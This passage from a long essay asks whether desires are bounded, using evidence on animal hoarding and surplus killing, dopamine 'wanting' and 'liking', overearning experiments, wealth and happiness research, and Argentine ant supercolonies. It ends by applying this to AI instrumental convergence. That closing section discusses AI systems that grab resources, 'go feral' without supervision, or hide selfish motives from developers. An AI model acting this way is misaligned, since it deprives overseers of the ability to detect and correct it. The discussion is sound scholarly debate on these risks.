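An animal may keep pursuing a reward it no longer enjoys. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that pursuit and enjoyment depend on partly separate brain processes. They use "liking" for the pleasure of a reward when it arrives and "wanting" for the pull of a reward, or of a cue for it. On their account, the chemical messenger dopamine produces wanting but not liking.

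Researchers measure liking in rats by facial reactions. Like human infants, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In some rats, researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they reacted normally when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths, and they could even learn to dislike the taste. When researchers stimulated dopamine systems in other rats, the animals pursued food more and ate more of it without showing more pleasure.

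*Dopamine in the Brain* describes an experiment in which mice engineered to lack dopamine learned where food was in a maze after receiving caffeine. They showed what they had learned when a drug later restored their dopamine. This makes it less likely that a rat that stops eating after losing its dopamine has forgotten how to find food or cannot learn.

Robinson and Berridge developed the distinction to explain addiction. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to drug cues, and that this change can last for years. The person then wants the drug more and more without liking it more. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a very low dose of cocaine. They said both buttons delivered only saline, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often.

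This complicates the idea of satiation, because if wanting can outlast liking, an animal may keep pursuing something that no longer gives it pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* cites an experiment that hints at this in healthy, lean people. Eating reduced their hunger but did not reduce their wanting in the same way. However, the researchers inferred wanting from how quickly people chose between foods, which does not show that they would have eaten more.

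Wanting and liking may seldom differ so much in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or a disorder such as addiction. Robinson and Berridge themselves hold that appetites and stress make the system more reactive, so a hungry animal's wanting should usually fall as it eats. Nobody has shown that a fox among sleeping gulls ever liked killing, or that it has stopped liking it.

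*Putting desire on a budget* offers a different reading of the dopamine experiments. Extra dopamine makes an animal work harder for its preferred food, but changing its dopamine does not change which food it prefers when no work is needed. Dopamine might then act like making the nuts easier to get in the earlier example, so that effort matters less but the desire itself is unchanged. That would move the point at which effort stops an animal, but it would not remove an internal limit. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites experiments in which raised dopamine made rats eat more as well as work harder. Effort alone would not easily explain the extra eating if the food was already in front of them.

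### Piles of one thing

The leopards, woodpeckers and oystercatchers all responded to a specific cue, and most gained little from the excess. A leopard gets no use from a sheep it kills but never eats, and the killing can bring it serious harm. On one farm in Stuart's records, a leopard killed 23 hens in one attack and 25 in another within a few days. The attacks ended after someone trapped a young male leopard there. An oystercatcher that sits on a giant egg gains no options and leaves its own eggs uncovered.

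Body fat and honey come closest to being general-purpose resources. An animal can use fat to migrate, fight, keep warm or feed its young, and a honeybee colony uses honey for most of its activities. But an animal that keeps getting fatter eventually becomes slower and less healthy, so it can do less. Extra honey has no such obvious drawback as long as the bees can defend it. Still, storing honey doesn't show that bees would collect anything else that might be useful.

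Without any external limit on these drives, foxes, woodpeckers and bees would end up with piles of dead birds, acorns and honey. These excesses support the claim that an inherited desire can lack a limit within the range an animal ever reaches, but they don't support instrumental convergence, because each animal piles up something different. Money would be a better test, because a person can use an excess of it for almost anything.

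A desire without a limit could still lead an animal to seek general-purpose resources if the animal had foresight. A leopard that wanted to kill as many sheep as possible and could plan ahead would have reason to stay strong, avoid traps and learn which farms were unguarded. It might spare most of a flock so that the survivors could breed. Predators that kill everything in a pen in one night don't appear to be planning like this.

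## Human wealth and status beyond need

People can exchange money for food, shelter, medicine or a few months without needing a job, and it keeps for decades, though inflation reduces its value. An acorn is useful as food, but it sprouts or rots if nobody eats it.

Like a red squirrel's midden, money can outlast its owner. A parent can leave it to several children, who may spend it on things the parent never thought of. Someone who has all she wants for herself may keep saving for her children, so it is hard to say how much of a fortune is surplus.

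A person with foresight therefore has a reason to want money even when some of her drives are satisfied. This reason should weaken as her savings grow, just as a second berry patch was useful only to an animal that might lose the first. Once she has covered every want she expects, with a margin for bad luck and something for her heirs, she has no instrumental reason to want more, so if she still does, the desire must have another source.

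### How a means becomes an end

The philosopher John Stuart Mill offers one explanation in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He writes that money in itself is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people first want it for what it will buy. But they associate it with those things for so long that they come to want it for itself. Mill thinks that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and that it can keep growing while the desires it once served are fading. One possible test is whether an old man with no heirs still wants money as he loses interest in travel, food and clothes. An instrumental desire for money should fade with those interests, but an intrinsic one need not.

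Mill gives a similar account of power and fame. He thinks they also bring some immediate pleasure, but that their strongest attraction is how much they help people get other things.

The process he describes is close to conditioned reinforcement. Money helps people satisfy almost every desire, so it has many more chances to become attractive than a chimpanzee's food token does. A resource's general usefulness could therefore lead people to want it for its own sake, even if they never reason about what it is good for. This would support Thorstad's Goal Pursuit without requiring the foresight Bostrom relies on.

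Mill bases all this on observing himself and other people. He holds that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are inseparable, but Robinson and Berridge's later work on wanting and liking suggests that people can want something without liking it. Mill does allow that people may keep pursuing things out of habit after they stop desiring them.

### Earning more than one can use

In ordinary life it is hard to tell whether someone earns too much, because she may be saving for retirement or may enjoy her job. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied the question with a task that removed such reasons, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013). Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for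 every 120. In a second phase they could eat their chocolates, but they knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers home.

High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while low earners earned 2.5. High earners therefore pressed the button about 214 times, although 86 presses would have earned everything they ate. With each of the other 128 presses, they gave up music for noise to earn chocolates they didn't eat. Low earners pressed about 300 times, only about 40% more than high earners, although each chocolate took them six times as many presses. Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", a tendency to work until one feels tired rather than until one has enough.

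The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that when researchers described the procedure to a separate group, these people estimated that about four chocolates would be best. People could apparently judge how much they would want when asked, which may count against the explanation that the high earners wanted a few spare chocolates in case they turned out to be hungry.

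A second experiment made a surplus harmful. Participants earned jokes, which a computer then showed them within a total of three minutes, so earning more jokes left less time for each. The ideal number averaged 6.6, or about 27 seconds per joke. Participants who started work without further instructions earned an average of 11.3, or 16 seconds per joke. Those who first had to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were significantly happier afterwards. Caution cannot explain the surplus, because spare jokes were no use as insurance. The participants wanted a limited number of jokes, but they did not use that limit to decide when to stop unless prompted to think about it.

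In a third experiment, every ten noises earned a chocolate. After 12 chocolates, some participants learned that they could keep listening to the noise but earn no more. They worked less than participants without a cap and reported being happier, so people were evidently not pressing the button for fun. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working*, a blog summary that misreports who was happier in the joke experiment, gives averages of about 9 chocolates earned with the cap and 15 without, with both groups eating about 7. If these figures are right, people differed widely in how much they earned. For the capped group to average 9, at least a quarter must have stopped before reaching 12. If the other group behaved the same way up to 12 chocolates, those who went past 12 must have averaged at least 20.

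*When enough is not enough* likewise points to differences between people, reporting that greedy people overearned more in a laboratory experiment with 153 participants. A follow-up survey suggested that they cared more about wealth, not that they minded the work less. In another experiment, participants overearned less the second time but still overearned.

Overearning is poor evidence for instrumental convergence, even though it is a form of surplus acquisition. The extra chocolates were useless, so an agent that wanted chocolates only as a means would have stopped sooner. The high earners behaved more like the imaginary bird that gets the same reward from burying its hundredth seed as from its first, and stops when it is tired.

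Hsee suggests only that people may do the same with money. American working hours are consistent with the idea. According to Chicago Booth Review, output per hour more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, but the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. If workers had received the whole gain and wanted only what they had in 1950, they could have worked fewer than 500 hours a year. But they may not have received all of it, many employers do not offer such short hours, and people may want things that nobody could buy in 1950.

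### How much people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". They presented the amounts as lottery prizes with equal odds, so that nobody would choose a smaller sum to avoid hard work or risk. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and fewer than a quarter of people chose the largest, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, a later post about the study.

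In 86 per cent of the countries surveyed, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. According to a calculation reported in Quartz, $1 million gives a 38-year-old who lives to 78 only $25,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million gives $250,000 a year, which is far more than most people need but still a limit.

Between 8 and 39 per cent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get. Those who did tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. Their share of the population did not depend on the country's economic development. A minority like this could greatly affect how a society divides its wealth, because its members would keep acquiring more after everyone else had stopped.

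These answers may be poor predictions of what people would do. Naming a sum commits a person to nothing, and someone who reaches $10 million may find that she now wants a larger house. Bain and Bongiorno's *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?* examines the view that new wants always replace satisfied ones. Economists had cited research on a 16-year American survey as evidence for this view. Bain and Bongiorno object that the research used highly selective subsets of the data, and they reanalyse all 11,865 responses. The view matters here because a person whose desires are limited at any one time could still never stop seeking more. If she always wants twice what she has, she will name a modest sum in any one survey, but her answer will rise with her savings.

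In five studies reported in *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel asked a total of 1,504 people to imagine winning different sums in a lottery. People expected to be happiest with a win of about £10 million and less happy with larger wins. Since a winner could give away the excess, they may have been thinking of envy, requests from relatives or the trouble of managing a fortune. The result agrees fairly well with the amounts in Bain and Bongiorno's study, but it too rests on predictions about an imaginary event.

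*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of people who do not work or do not need to, reports that the vast majority of real lottery winners keep working even after large wins. This does not show that they want more money, because a job also provides company and something to do. Chan and colleagues take the winners' behaviour as a sign of the non-financial value of work. Many people do stop earning when they retire, though often at an age when others expect them to, and the review reports that retired people are generally happy with their lives if they chose to retire. A more direct test would record the sum people name, wait for some of them to reach it, and check whether they still take risks or give up leisure to get more.

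### Feeling no better and wanting no more

People can be satiated with money in two senses. More money may no longer make them feel better, or they may no longer try to get more. Research on income and happiness concerns the first, but people often cite it as if it settled the second.

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 American survey responses in 2010 and concluded that emotional well-being, how people feel from day to day, stopped improving above a household income of about $75,000. People's evaluations of their lives as a whole still improved above that income, as *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* notes. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their smartphones to say how they felt at the time, found instead that average happiness rose with the logarithm of income to well beyond $200,000, with no plateau. This means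 that each doubling of income went with the same rise in happiness, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $200,000 to $400,000.

The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. They suggest that money may do little to relieve these people's remaining miseries, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their survey's yes-or-no questions about the previous day could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. People with high incomes already scored 89 per cent of the maximum for positive feelings.

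All these effects are small. Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That range covers a little over four doublings of income, so each doubling went with about 1.2 points. At that rate, one more point corresponds to about $12,000 more a year for the poorer household and about $200,000 more for the richer one, even though happiness never levels off.

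The $100,000 threshold has also been criticised. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took it from Kahneman and Deaton's work instead of estimating it from the new data. *Income and emotional well-being* (Bennedsen, 2024) finds that the threshold that best fits those data is between $175,000 and $250,000, above which happiness stayed flat as income rose, for happy and unhappy people alike. But only about 9 per cent of the sample reported incomes of $250,000 or more, and the data divide them into just three income groups. Bennedsen calls for more research before anyone draws a definite conclusion.

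Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared the general sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129, and found that the wealthy were substantially happier. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he argues that this continued rise in happiness with wealth counts against the worry that people are not pursuing what makes them happy. However, this comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to money, since cheerful people may also earn more. Lottery studies avoid this problem because winners are chosen by chance. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, found that large wins in Sweden raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

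None of these studies measures when people stop striving. Suppose doubling a lawyer's income would make her 1.2 points happier, but the longer hours would make her 2 points less happy. She might well turn down the extra work, even though happiness still rises with income at her level. A colleague whose happiness no longer rises with income might take the work to impress his brother. Participants in the chocolate experiment kept working past the point where a cap would have made them happier, so people clearly do not always stop striving when having more no longer makes them happier.

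### Why status is harder to satisfy

Like rank among animals, human status depends on where others stand. If everyone's income doubles, a person can buy more, but her position stays the same.

A limited desire for status can produce a desire for money with no fixed limit. Suppose two neighbours start with 100 units of wealth, and each wants to be 10 per cent richer than the other. One raises his wealth to 110, the other raises his to 121, and after 20 such moves the leader has about 673. Either would have stopped at 110 if the other had stayed at 100. Unlike Hobbes's rivals, who need more power because they threaten each other, these neighbours keep going only because they compare their wealth.

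*Income and Well-Being*, a Chinese study, offers some evidence that people compare themselves with others. People with higher incomes tended to be happier and more satisfied, but people in richer counties did not. If higher income made people happier regardless of what others earned, we would expect people in richer counties to be happier too. Negative emotions, by contrast, were less common both among people with higher incomes and in richer counties. The researchers suggest that hunger and cold are painful whatever anyone else has. On this view, a country's growing wealth can satisfy the drives for food and warmth but not the desire to be ahead of others.

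Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people's well-being can improve when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. People generally expect a man of 60 to work but not a man of 70, so an unemployed man's standing can improve with age without any change in what he owns.

The desire for status may still have a limit for some people. A chess player may care only what the other members of her club think, and be content once they respect her. Someone who does badly when competing for wealth can also take up gardening and compare himself with other gardeners.

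The desire for power includes at least two motives, the desire to control others and the desire not to be controlled. The desire for autonomy, unlike perhaps the desire for control, has a stopping point, because once nobody can give a person orders, having more subordinates would not make her any freer. Bain and Bongiorno's respondents with unlimited wants valued both power and independence, so their answers do not separate the two motives. Researchers could do so by offering people a choice between a job with many subordinates and a strict superior, and a job with neither. If most people chose the second job, we would have less reason to expect them to keep seeking power once they were secure. Autonomy would still be a general-purpose resource, and someone with powerful enemies might need a lot of power to keep it.

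### Sharing, storage and inheritance

About 15,000 years ago, almost everyone lived in small, mobile bands and gathered wild food. In *The economics of early inequality*, Dow and Reed (2023) write that present-day mobile foragers live in bands of a few dozen people, with norms that favour sharing food and oppose self-aggrandisement. They think prehistoric bands were probably highly egalitarian too. In *Pathways to social inequality*, Haynie, Kavanagh and colleagues (2021) contrast this equality with the strict hierarchies of many other primates, and note that deliberate levelling may have helped to maintain equality.

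Norms against self-aggrandisement suggest that some people would otherwise try to rise above the rest. But mobile foragers also have little opportunity to accumulate wealth. Dow and Reed list several practical reasons for their equality: they store little food, own few lasting assets, can all use the surrounding land, and almost all have access to weapons they could use against a bully.

Sharing also provides much of the security that a store would. Suppose a hunter who hunts and eats alone makes a kill, and so has fresh meat, on 25 per cent of days. If five such hunters with independent luck share whatever they catch, they have meat on 76 per cent of days, and ten hunters have it on 94 per cent, though each gets a smaller share of any one kill. A hunter who gives away meat he cannot finish loses little and can expect his companions to feed him next week. He may therefore have no wish to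 store meat, even if he thinks carefully about the future.

Dow and Reed model how equality ended. In their model, groups produce food at sites of differing quality, and each additional person adds less food than the one before. Anyone may join a site while it has few people, but once there are enough to keep watch and punish intruders, they can exclude outsiders. As the regional population grows, people without a good site have to live on less, until the insiders gain by hiring them.

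The table gives an example. A good site with *n* people yields 12√*n* units of food, and nine people are enough to close it.

| Regional population | Food per person at open sites | People at the good site | Food per insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 4, and anyone may join | 6 |
| Medium | 3 | 9 insiders | 4 |
| High | 1.5 | 9 insiders and 7 hired workers | 4.2 |

In the last row the 16 people produce 48 units. The insiders give each worker 1.5, as much as he could get elsewhere, and divide the remaining 37.5 among themselves. Each insider now eats almost three times as much as a worker. Everyone wants food just as much as in the first row. Only the number of people and the insiders' ability to exclude outsiders have changed. The model is deliberately simple, and it assumes that the insiders lose no food by threatening violence. Its main steps fit the broad record, in which, before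 anyone farmed, foragers who settled in one place had larger groups, more stored food and more stratification than mobile ones.

Inheritance makes such differences last. Dow and Reed summarise research by Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues on 21 small-scale societies. In farming and herding societies, parents passed on land and livestock more reliably than strength or social ties, and these societies were substantially more unequal than those of hunter-gatherers. To see why, suppose one generation of a family is lucky. If each generation passes on a fifth of its advantage, less than 1 per cent is left after three generations, compared with 22 per cent if each passes on three fifths. Later luck can then add to what remains.

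Haynie and colleagues found a similar pattern in 408 non-industrial societies, most of them described by observers between 1860 and 1960. Hereditary social classes were more likely in societies with larger populations, intensive agriculture and large domestic animals. They were also more likely where a single heir inherited the land and where political office passed down within families. The data cover each society at only one point in time, so they do not show which came first. An heir may also hold a great estate without ever having tried to get more than he needed, and his landless younger brother may want wealth far more.

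## Limits on expansion: bounded desire or bounded ability

An animal acquires as much as it wants or as much as it can get with the effort and risk it will accept, whichever is less. In most of the animal cases, we can't tell from the amount acquired which limit applied. Similarly, a landless man who longs for an estate owns no more land than a hermit who wants none, so their holdings don't show which of them is content.

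Like the two nut gatherers earlier, animals with different desires may behave alike until a resource takes less effort to get or keep. Suppose two animals can each patrol for 12 hours a day, and each hectare takes two hours. A contented animal wants six hectares and an insatiable one wants all the land it can get, so both hold six. If half the neighbours die and each hectare takes only one hour, the contented animal keeps its six hectares and the insatiable one expands to 12. The table adds a third animal, which wants nine hectares.

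| Patrol needed per hectare | Wants 6 hectares | Wants 9 hectares | Wants all it can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Half an hour | 6 | 9 | 24 |

One test is to make the resource easier to get and see whether the animal takes more. If it does, its old stopping point came from a limit on its ability. If it later stops with more still in easy reach, its desire probably has a limit too. A single change may not distinguish the insatiable animal from the one that wants nine hectares, because both expand when the work is first halved. The test can also mislead if another constraint takes over. For example, if new rivals stop the insatiable animal at nine hectares, it will look just like the one that wants nine.

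An animal's other drives complicate the test. A male baboon who guards a female all day has to give up food, and he might guard her longer if food were easier to find. But some conflicts between drives remain even when getting more takes no effort. If Thorstad's desire for money had no limit of its own, his concern for other people would still stop him from robbing a bank.

### Applying the test

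The table shows the test's result for each case described so far. "Ability" means only that the animal took more once a constraint was gone, so its desire may still have a limit at some larger amount.

| Case | Constraint removed | Result | Limit it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutcrackers burying seeds | No test | – | Unknown |
| Red squirrels filling middens | No test | – | Unknown |
| Acorn woodpeckers storing acorns | Storage space | Put over 700 pounds in a wall | Ability |
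| Honeybees storing honey | Storage space | Filled the added boxes | Ability |
| Great tits holding land | Some neighbours | Took larger territories | Ability |
| Ngogo chimpanzees holding land | Some neighbours | Took 22 per cent more land | Ability, if they wanted land |
| Land mammals using space | Shortage of food | No consistent change | Unclear |
| Baboons seeking rank | No test | – | Unknown |
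| Pigeons preferring a choice | No test | – | Unknown |
| Leopards killing livestock | Prey's escape | Killed up to 51 animals | Ability |
| Caracals killing livestock | Prey's escape | Usually killed one | Desire or effort |
| Foxes killing gulls | Prey's escape | Killed far more than they ate | Ability |
| Pet cats eating | Effort of hunting | Many stay slim | Desire |
| People earning chocolates | Most of the work | Earned more than they ate | Ability (fatigue) |
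| People naming an ideal fortune | Work and risk, in imagination | Most chose $10 million or less | Desire, if they meant it |

Seven cases suggest that ability limits expansion and only two suggest that desire does. This count exaggerates how often animals' desire is unbounded, because the news covers woodpeckers that fill a wall with acorns and not those that leave one half empty.

The gaps in the table are also a problem, because rank and freedom of choice are among the best candidates for general-purpose resources and neither has been properly tested. Rank may never be, since an animal in first place cannot rise further. Most of the animals that took more were storing acorns, honey or dead prey, with land as the main exception.

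### Growth that no member wants

A population can expand when a constraint disappears even if none of its members wants it to. Suppose each pair of animals raises an average of 2.2 young that survive to breed. The population grows by 10 per cent a generation, and after about 73 generations it is a thousand times larger. This can happen even if every animal stops eating when it is full and has no interest in new territory. Satisfying the animals' desires won't stop the growth, because they were never aiming at it, but limited food, predators or disease eventually will.

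Argentine ants are an extreme example. Their young queens stay in the colony where they were born, and the colony spreads by budding, in which workers and queens walk to a new nest site together. *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) found that colonies in the species' native range were typically 25 to 500 metres across. *Evolution of supercolonies* (Giraud, Pedersen and Keller, 2002) had identified one that extended 6,000 kilometres along the coast of southern Europe, where people had accidentally introduced the ants.

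Biologists call such colonies supercolonies. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, proposes using the word for colonies that can grow without bounds when conditions are suitable. He reports that the same supercolony also occupies 1,000 kilometres of California and 2,800 kilometres of Australia. Ants from these places accept one another as members of the same colony. Van Wilgenburg, Torres and Tsutsui (2010), in *The global expansion of a single ant supercolony*, tested how ants from different continents behave towards each other.

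Researchers disagree about what allowed the ants to spread so far. Giraud and colleagues suggested that the ants changed after they arrived in Europe. Selection might have removed the rarer versions of the genes that ants use to recognise outsiders, so fewer ants had a reason to fight. If so, the move to Europe changed the ants as well as their surroundings, and their spread there would not clearly show what had held them back before.

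All three of these researchers later worked on the 2006 study by Pedersen and colleagues, which counts against their own explanation. The study compared 158 nests from four native and six introduced populations. In both ranges, workers from the same nest were effectively unrelated, which contradicted earlier researchers' assumption that native colonies were close families. The native colonies were supercolonies too, only much smaller. When workers from different native nests were put together, those from the same supercolony never fought in 14 pairings of nests, while those from different supercolonies fought in more than 71 per cent of 21 pairings.

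In the Argentine ants' native range, a rival supercolony could be as close as 13 metres away. Where they were introduced, the ants could spread until they reached a serious competitor, and Moffett thinks the lack of well-matched competitors explains their success. Some change in the ants may also have helped. *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile*, a later review by Angulo, Guénard and colleagues (2024), links low genetic diversity in introduced populations to low aggression. But the ants did not need a new way of life or a new desire for land in order to spread.

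Individual ants do not know how far the expansion reaches. Moffett cites an experiment in which researchers marked workers with food dye and found them up to 50 metres from the food two weeks later. People carried the ants across oceans, usually without noticing. Within each region, it was enough that queens laid eggs, workers gathered food and some of them moved to empty nest sites nearby. The biologist Deborah Gordon denies that any single functioning colony stretches for miles, but whether or not she is right, the expansion does not require any worker to want more territory.

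We could instead treat the colony as the agent, since Moffett compares its ants to the cells of a body. A supercolony would then look like an agent that never has enough. A worker may stop drinking when she is full, but Angulo and colleagues report that access to sugary food makes colonies grow faster and can help them spread into new habitats. Workers also kill up to 90 per cent of their colony's mature queens in late spring, but they seem to kill the less productive ones, and the deaths allow new queens to develop, so this need not be restraint. Unlimited growth is not typical of ants, though, since mature colonies of most species fall within a narrow range of sizes, according to Moffett.

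### What stopped the ants

Ant supercolonies have run into each other near San Diego. Moffett reports that more than a million ants die each month in battles between two of them, along borders only centimetres wide.

Dry ground is a better-tested limit. In 2006, Sean Menke and David Holway described using drip irrigation to water dry land next to areas the ants already occupied. The ants spread into the watered ground and retreated when the watering stopped. The experiment applies the constraint-removal test to a population, and restoring the constraint makes the result more convincing.

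Hathaway, Menke and Holway (2025), in *Historical resurveys provide support for abiotic limits to Argentine ant invasion*, looked for the same limit over a longer period at Torrey Pines State Reserve, on the coast near San Diego. In the mid-1990s the ants were at 71 of 95 sampling points. By the time of the new survey they had disappeared from 27 of those points and had not reached any of the 24 where they had been absent. Losses were more common than expected on the soils that held the least water. The new survey used fewer traps for fewer days, which could have exaggerated the decline, but the researchers also searched at least twice wherever the ants seemed to have disappeared, and put out bait if they found none. Schulze-Sylvester, Corronca and Paris (2018), in *Growing Industries, Growing Invasions?*, found that dry shrubland had also confined the ants to a small area of irrigated vineyards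 in an Argentine wine-growing valley.

*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* describes a study of 150 sites in New Zealand where people had recorded invasive ants. The ants had disappeared from 40 per cent of the sites, and many of the surviving populations had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two nests. Colonies there last 14 years on average, according to Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don’t last in New Zealand*.

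Nobody knows why the colonies collapse. Phil Lester, who worked on the study, suspects a pathogen or parasite, and notes in *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011) that the ants' genetic similarity might make them more susceptible. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* instead points to depleted prey, citing evidence from another invasion that the ants ate less animal food the longer they had occupied a site. But Angulo and colleagues report that this trend later reversed at the same site, so any prey shortage may have been temporary.

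All of these limits come from outside the colony. They stop a population of ants from expanding, but they don't show whether a worker's desire for anything is bounded. When Menke and Holway watered the soil, workers may have moved in just because the damp ground was comfortable.

### Limits of mind

A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that most animals are not clever enough to seek much more than they do. Limited intelligence can restrict what an animal acquires, even if its desires are strong.

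One such limit is how far ahead the animal can plan. Suppose it could improve a feeding site by giving up 10 units of food today, and then get one extra unit a day for 30 days. An animal that looks five days ahead expects to lose 5 units and leaves the site alone, while one that looks 30 days ahead expects to gain 20. They may want food equally, but only the second has a reason to invest. An inherited drive can make up for a short planning horizon, as a nutcracker's readiness to bury seeds may do, but only where the same investment repeatedly benefited the animal's ancestors, which rules out new opportunities.

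Animals also have trouble keeping what they get. Because of theft and spoilage, a surplus from one good year seldom lasts for many more.

Few animals can delegate the defence of what they hold. The insatiable animal in the earlier example stopped at six hectares because it could patrol for only 12 hours a day. A human landowner can pay guards to patrol instead. If each hectare yields 3 units of food a day and a guard who can watch six hectares is paid 10 units, the owner gains 8 units a day from each additional guard, and the owner's working day no longer limits the size of the estate. To hire guards, an animal would have to make an agreement with them and get them to keep it. Male chimpanzees patrol together, but they can't hire others to patrol for them.

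Argentine ants avoid this problem without any agreement, because new land feeds new workers, who then occupy it. This helps explain how they can hold far more territory than any chimpanzee community, though chimpanzees are much better at planning.

The lack of exchange also limits how much of a resource an animal can use. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of food, water and warmth, and lives where only food is easy to find. It has no use for an eleventh unit of food. If it could exchange food for water and warmth one for one, it could use 30 units. Some primates exchange grooming for support in fights, but no animal in these cases has anything it can exchange as widely as money.

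Exchange makes food a more general-purpose resource in this example, and the animal wants three times as much of it. But its desire for food is still limited, because all three of its needs are limited. Better planning, storage and delegation would help it reach that limit but would not remove it. The animal would want unlimited food only if it also had something like rivals it had to stay ahead of, needs that grew as it met them, or a desire for food stores for their own sake.

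### What people do when these limits lift

People can plan decades ahead, save, hire others and exchange money for most things they want. If animals stop seeking more resources only because they lack these abilities, we might expect people to seek wealth and power with little restraint.

Some human evidence fits this expectation, such as Dow and Reed's account of how inequality began once people could exclude outsiders. The spread of people across the world is weaker evidence because, like the ants, people could have filled a continent through births and short moves, with each family wanting only enough land to live on.

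Bain and Bongiorno's survey suggests that most people's desire for money has a limit. But someone who wants only a modest fortune could still want a lot of power.

It is hard to tell whether people's desire for power is bounded, because hardly anyone has been offered more power without drawbacks. A clerk who has never tried to rule his country may be content with his life, or may just know that he would fail. Turning down a promotion is better evidence, because the person could have had the job. But promotions often bring longer hours and more worry, so someone who declines one may still want the power. We would need to see whether people still declined power when it came with no extra work, no danger and no harm to anyone they cared about.

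People who have held great power are not a typical sample. Suppose one person in ten wants power without limit, and such a person is 20 times as likely as anyone else to reach high office. About 69 per cent of those in high office will then want power without limit. Someone who studied only rulers would wrongly conclude that most people want power without limit.

The evidence on people therefore counts against the claim that any intelligent creature with many drives will seek unlimited power once it has the means. But if political office goes to whoever tries hardest to get it, a small insatiable minority could hold most of the power, even if most people want to be left alone.

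## What carries over from evolved drives to trained ones

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history. Intelligence, like horns, helps an agent reach its goals but does not supply them. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection. AI systems were not shaped by generations of famine or competition for land, so Zador and LeCun expect their intelligence to serve whatever goals people set.

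They support this with other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants, they write, cooperate closely and have no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males occasionally fight over them. Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, so this is fair evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. But the sexes differ in what they would gain from dominance, so the elephant evidence fits equally well whether selection gave males a drive that females lack or animals seek dominance where it is useful.

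Turner's *review of debate on instrumental convergence* points out a gap in the reasoning. Even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, something else might too. Turner does credit the article with a good question about why an objective that people choose should give a machine any reason to seek power.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection, because they vary, some succeed better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. In the wild, natural selection tends to favour animals that protect themselves and take what they can, so Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish and dominant AI systems.

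Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders favoured meek and obedient dogs and often killed aggressive ones, so selection produced the opposite of selfishness. They count a population as domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. By that definition, they argue, AI systems are still domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, copy and release.

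Boudry and Friederich think this can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

Breeders can also change traits unintentionally. White leghorn hens work less for food than jungle fowl do, though probably nobody bred them for that. Likewise, a developer who always keeps the system that completes the most tasks might unknowingly favour systems that grab resources. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out signs of selfishness, but developers can do this only for the signs they detect.

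A selfish system might hide its motives from developers to avoid being weeded out. Boudry and Friederich reply that this presupposes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Their reply works against Hendrycks, but not if the selfishness has a source other than selection. Instrumental convergence could be such a source, and they deliberately leave it aside in this paper.

### Usefulness without ancestry

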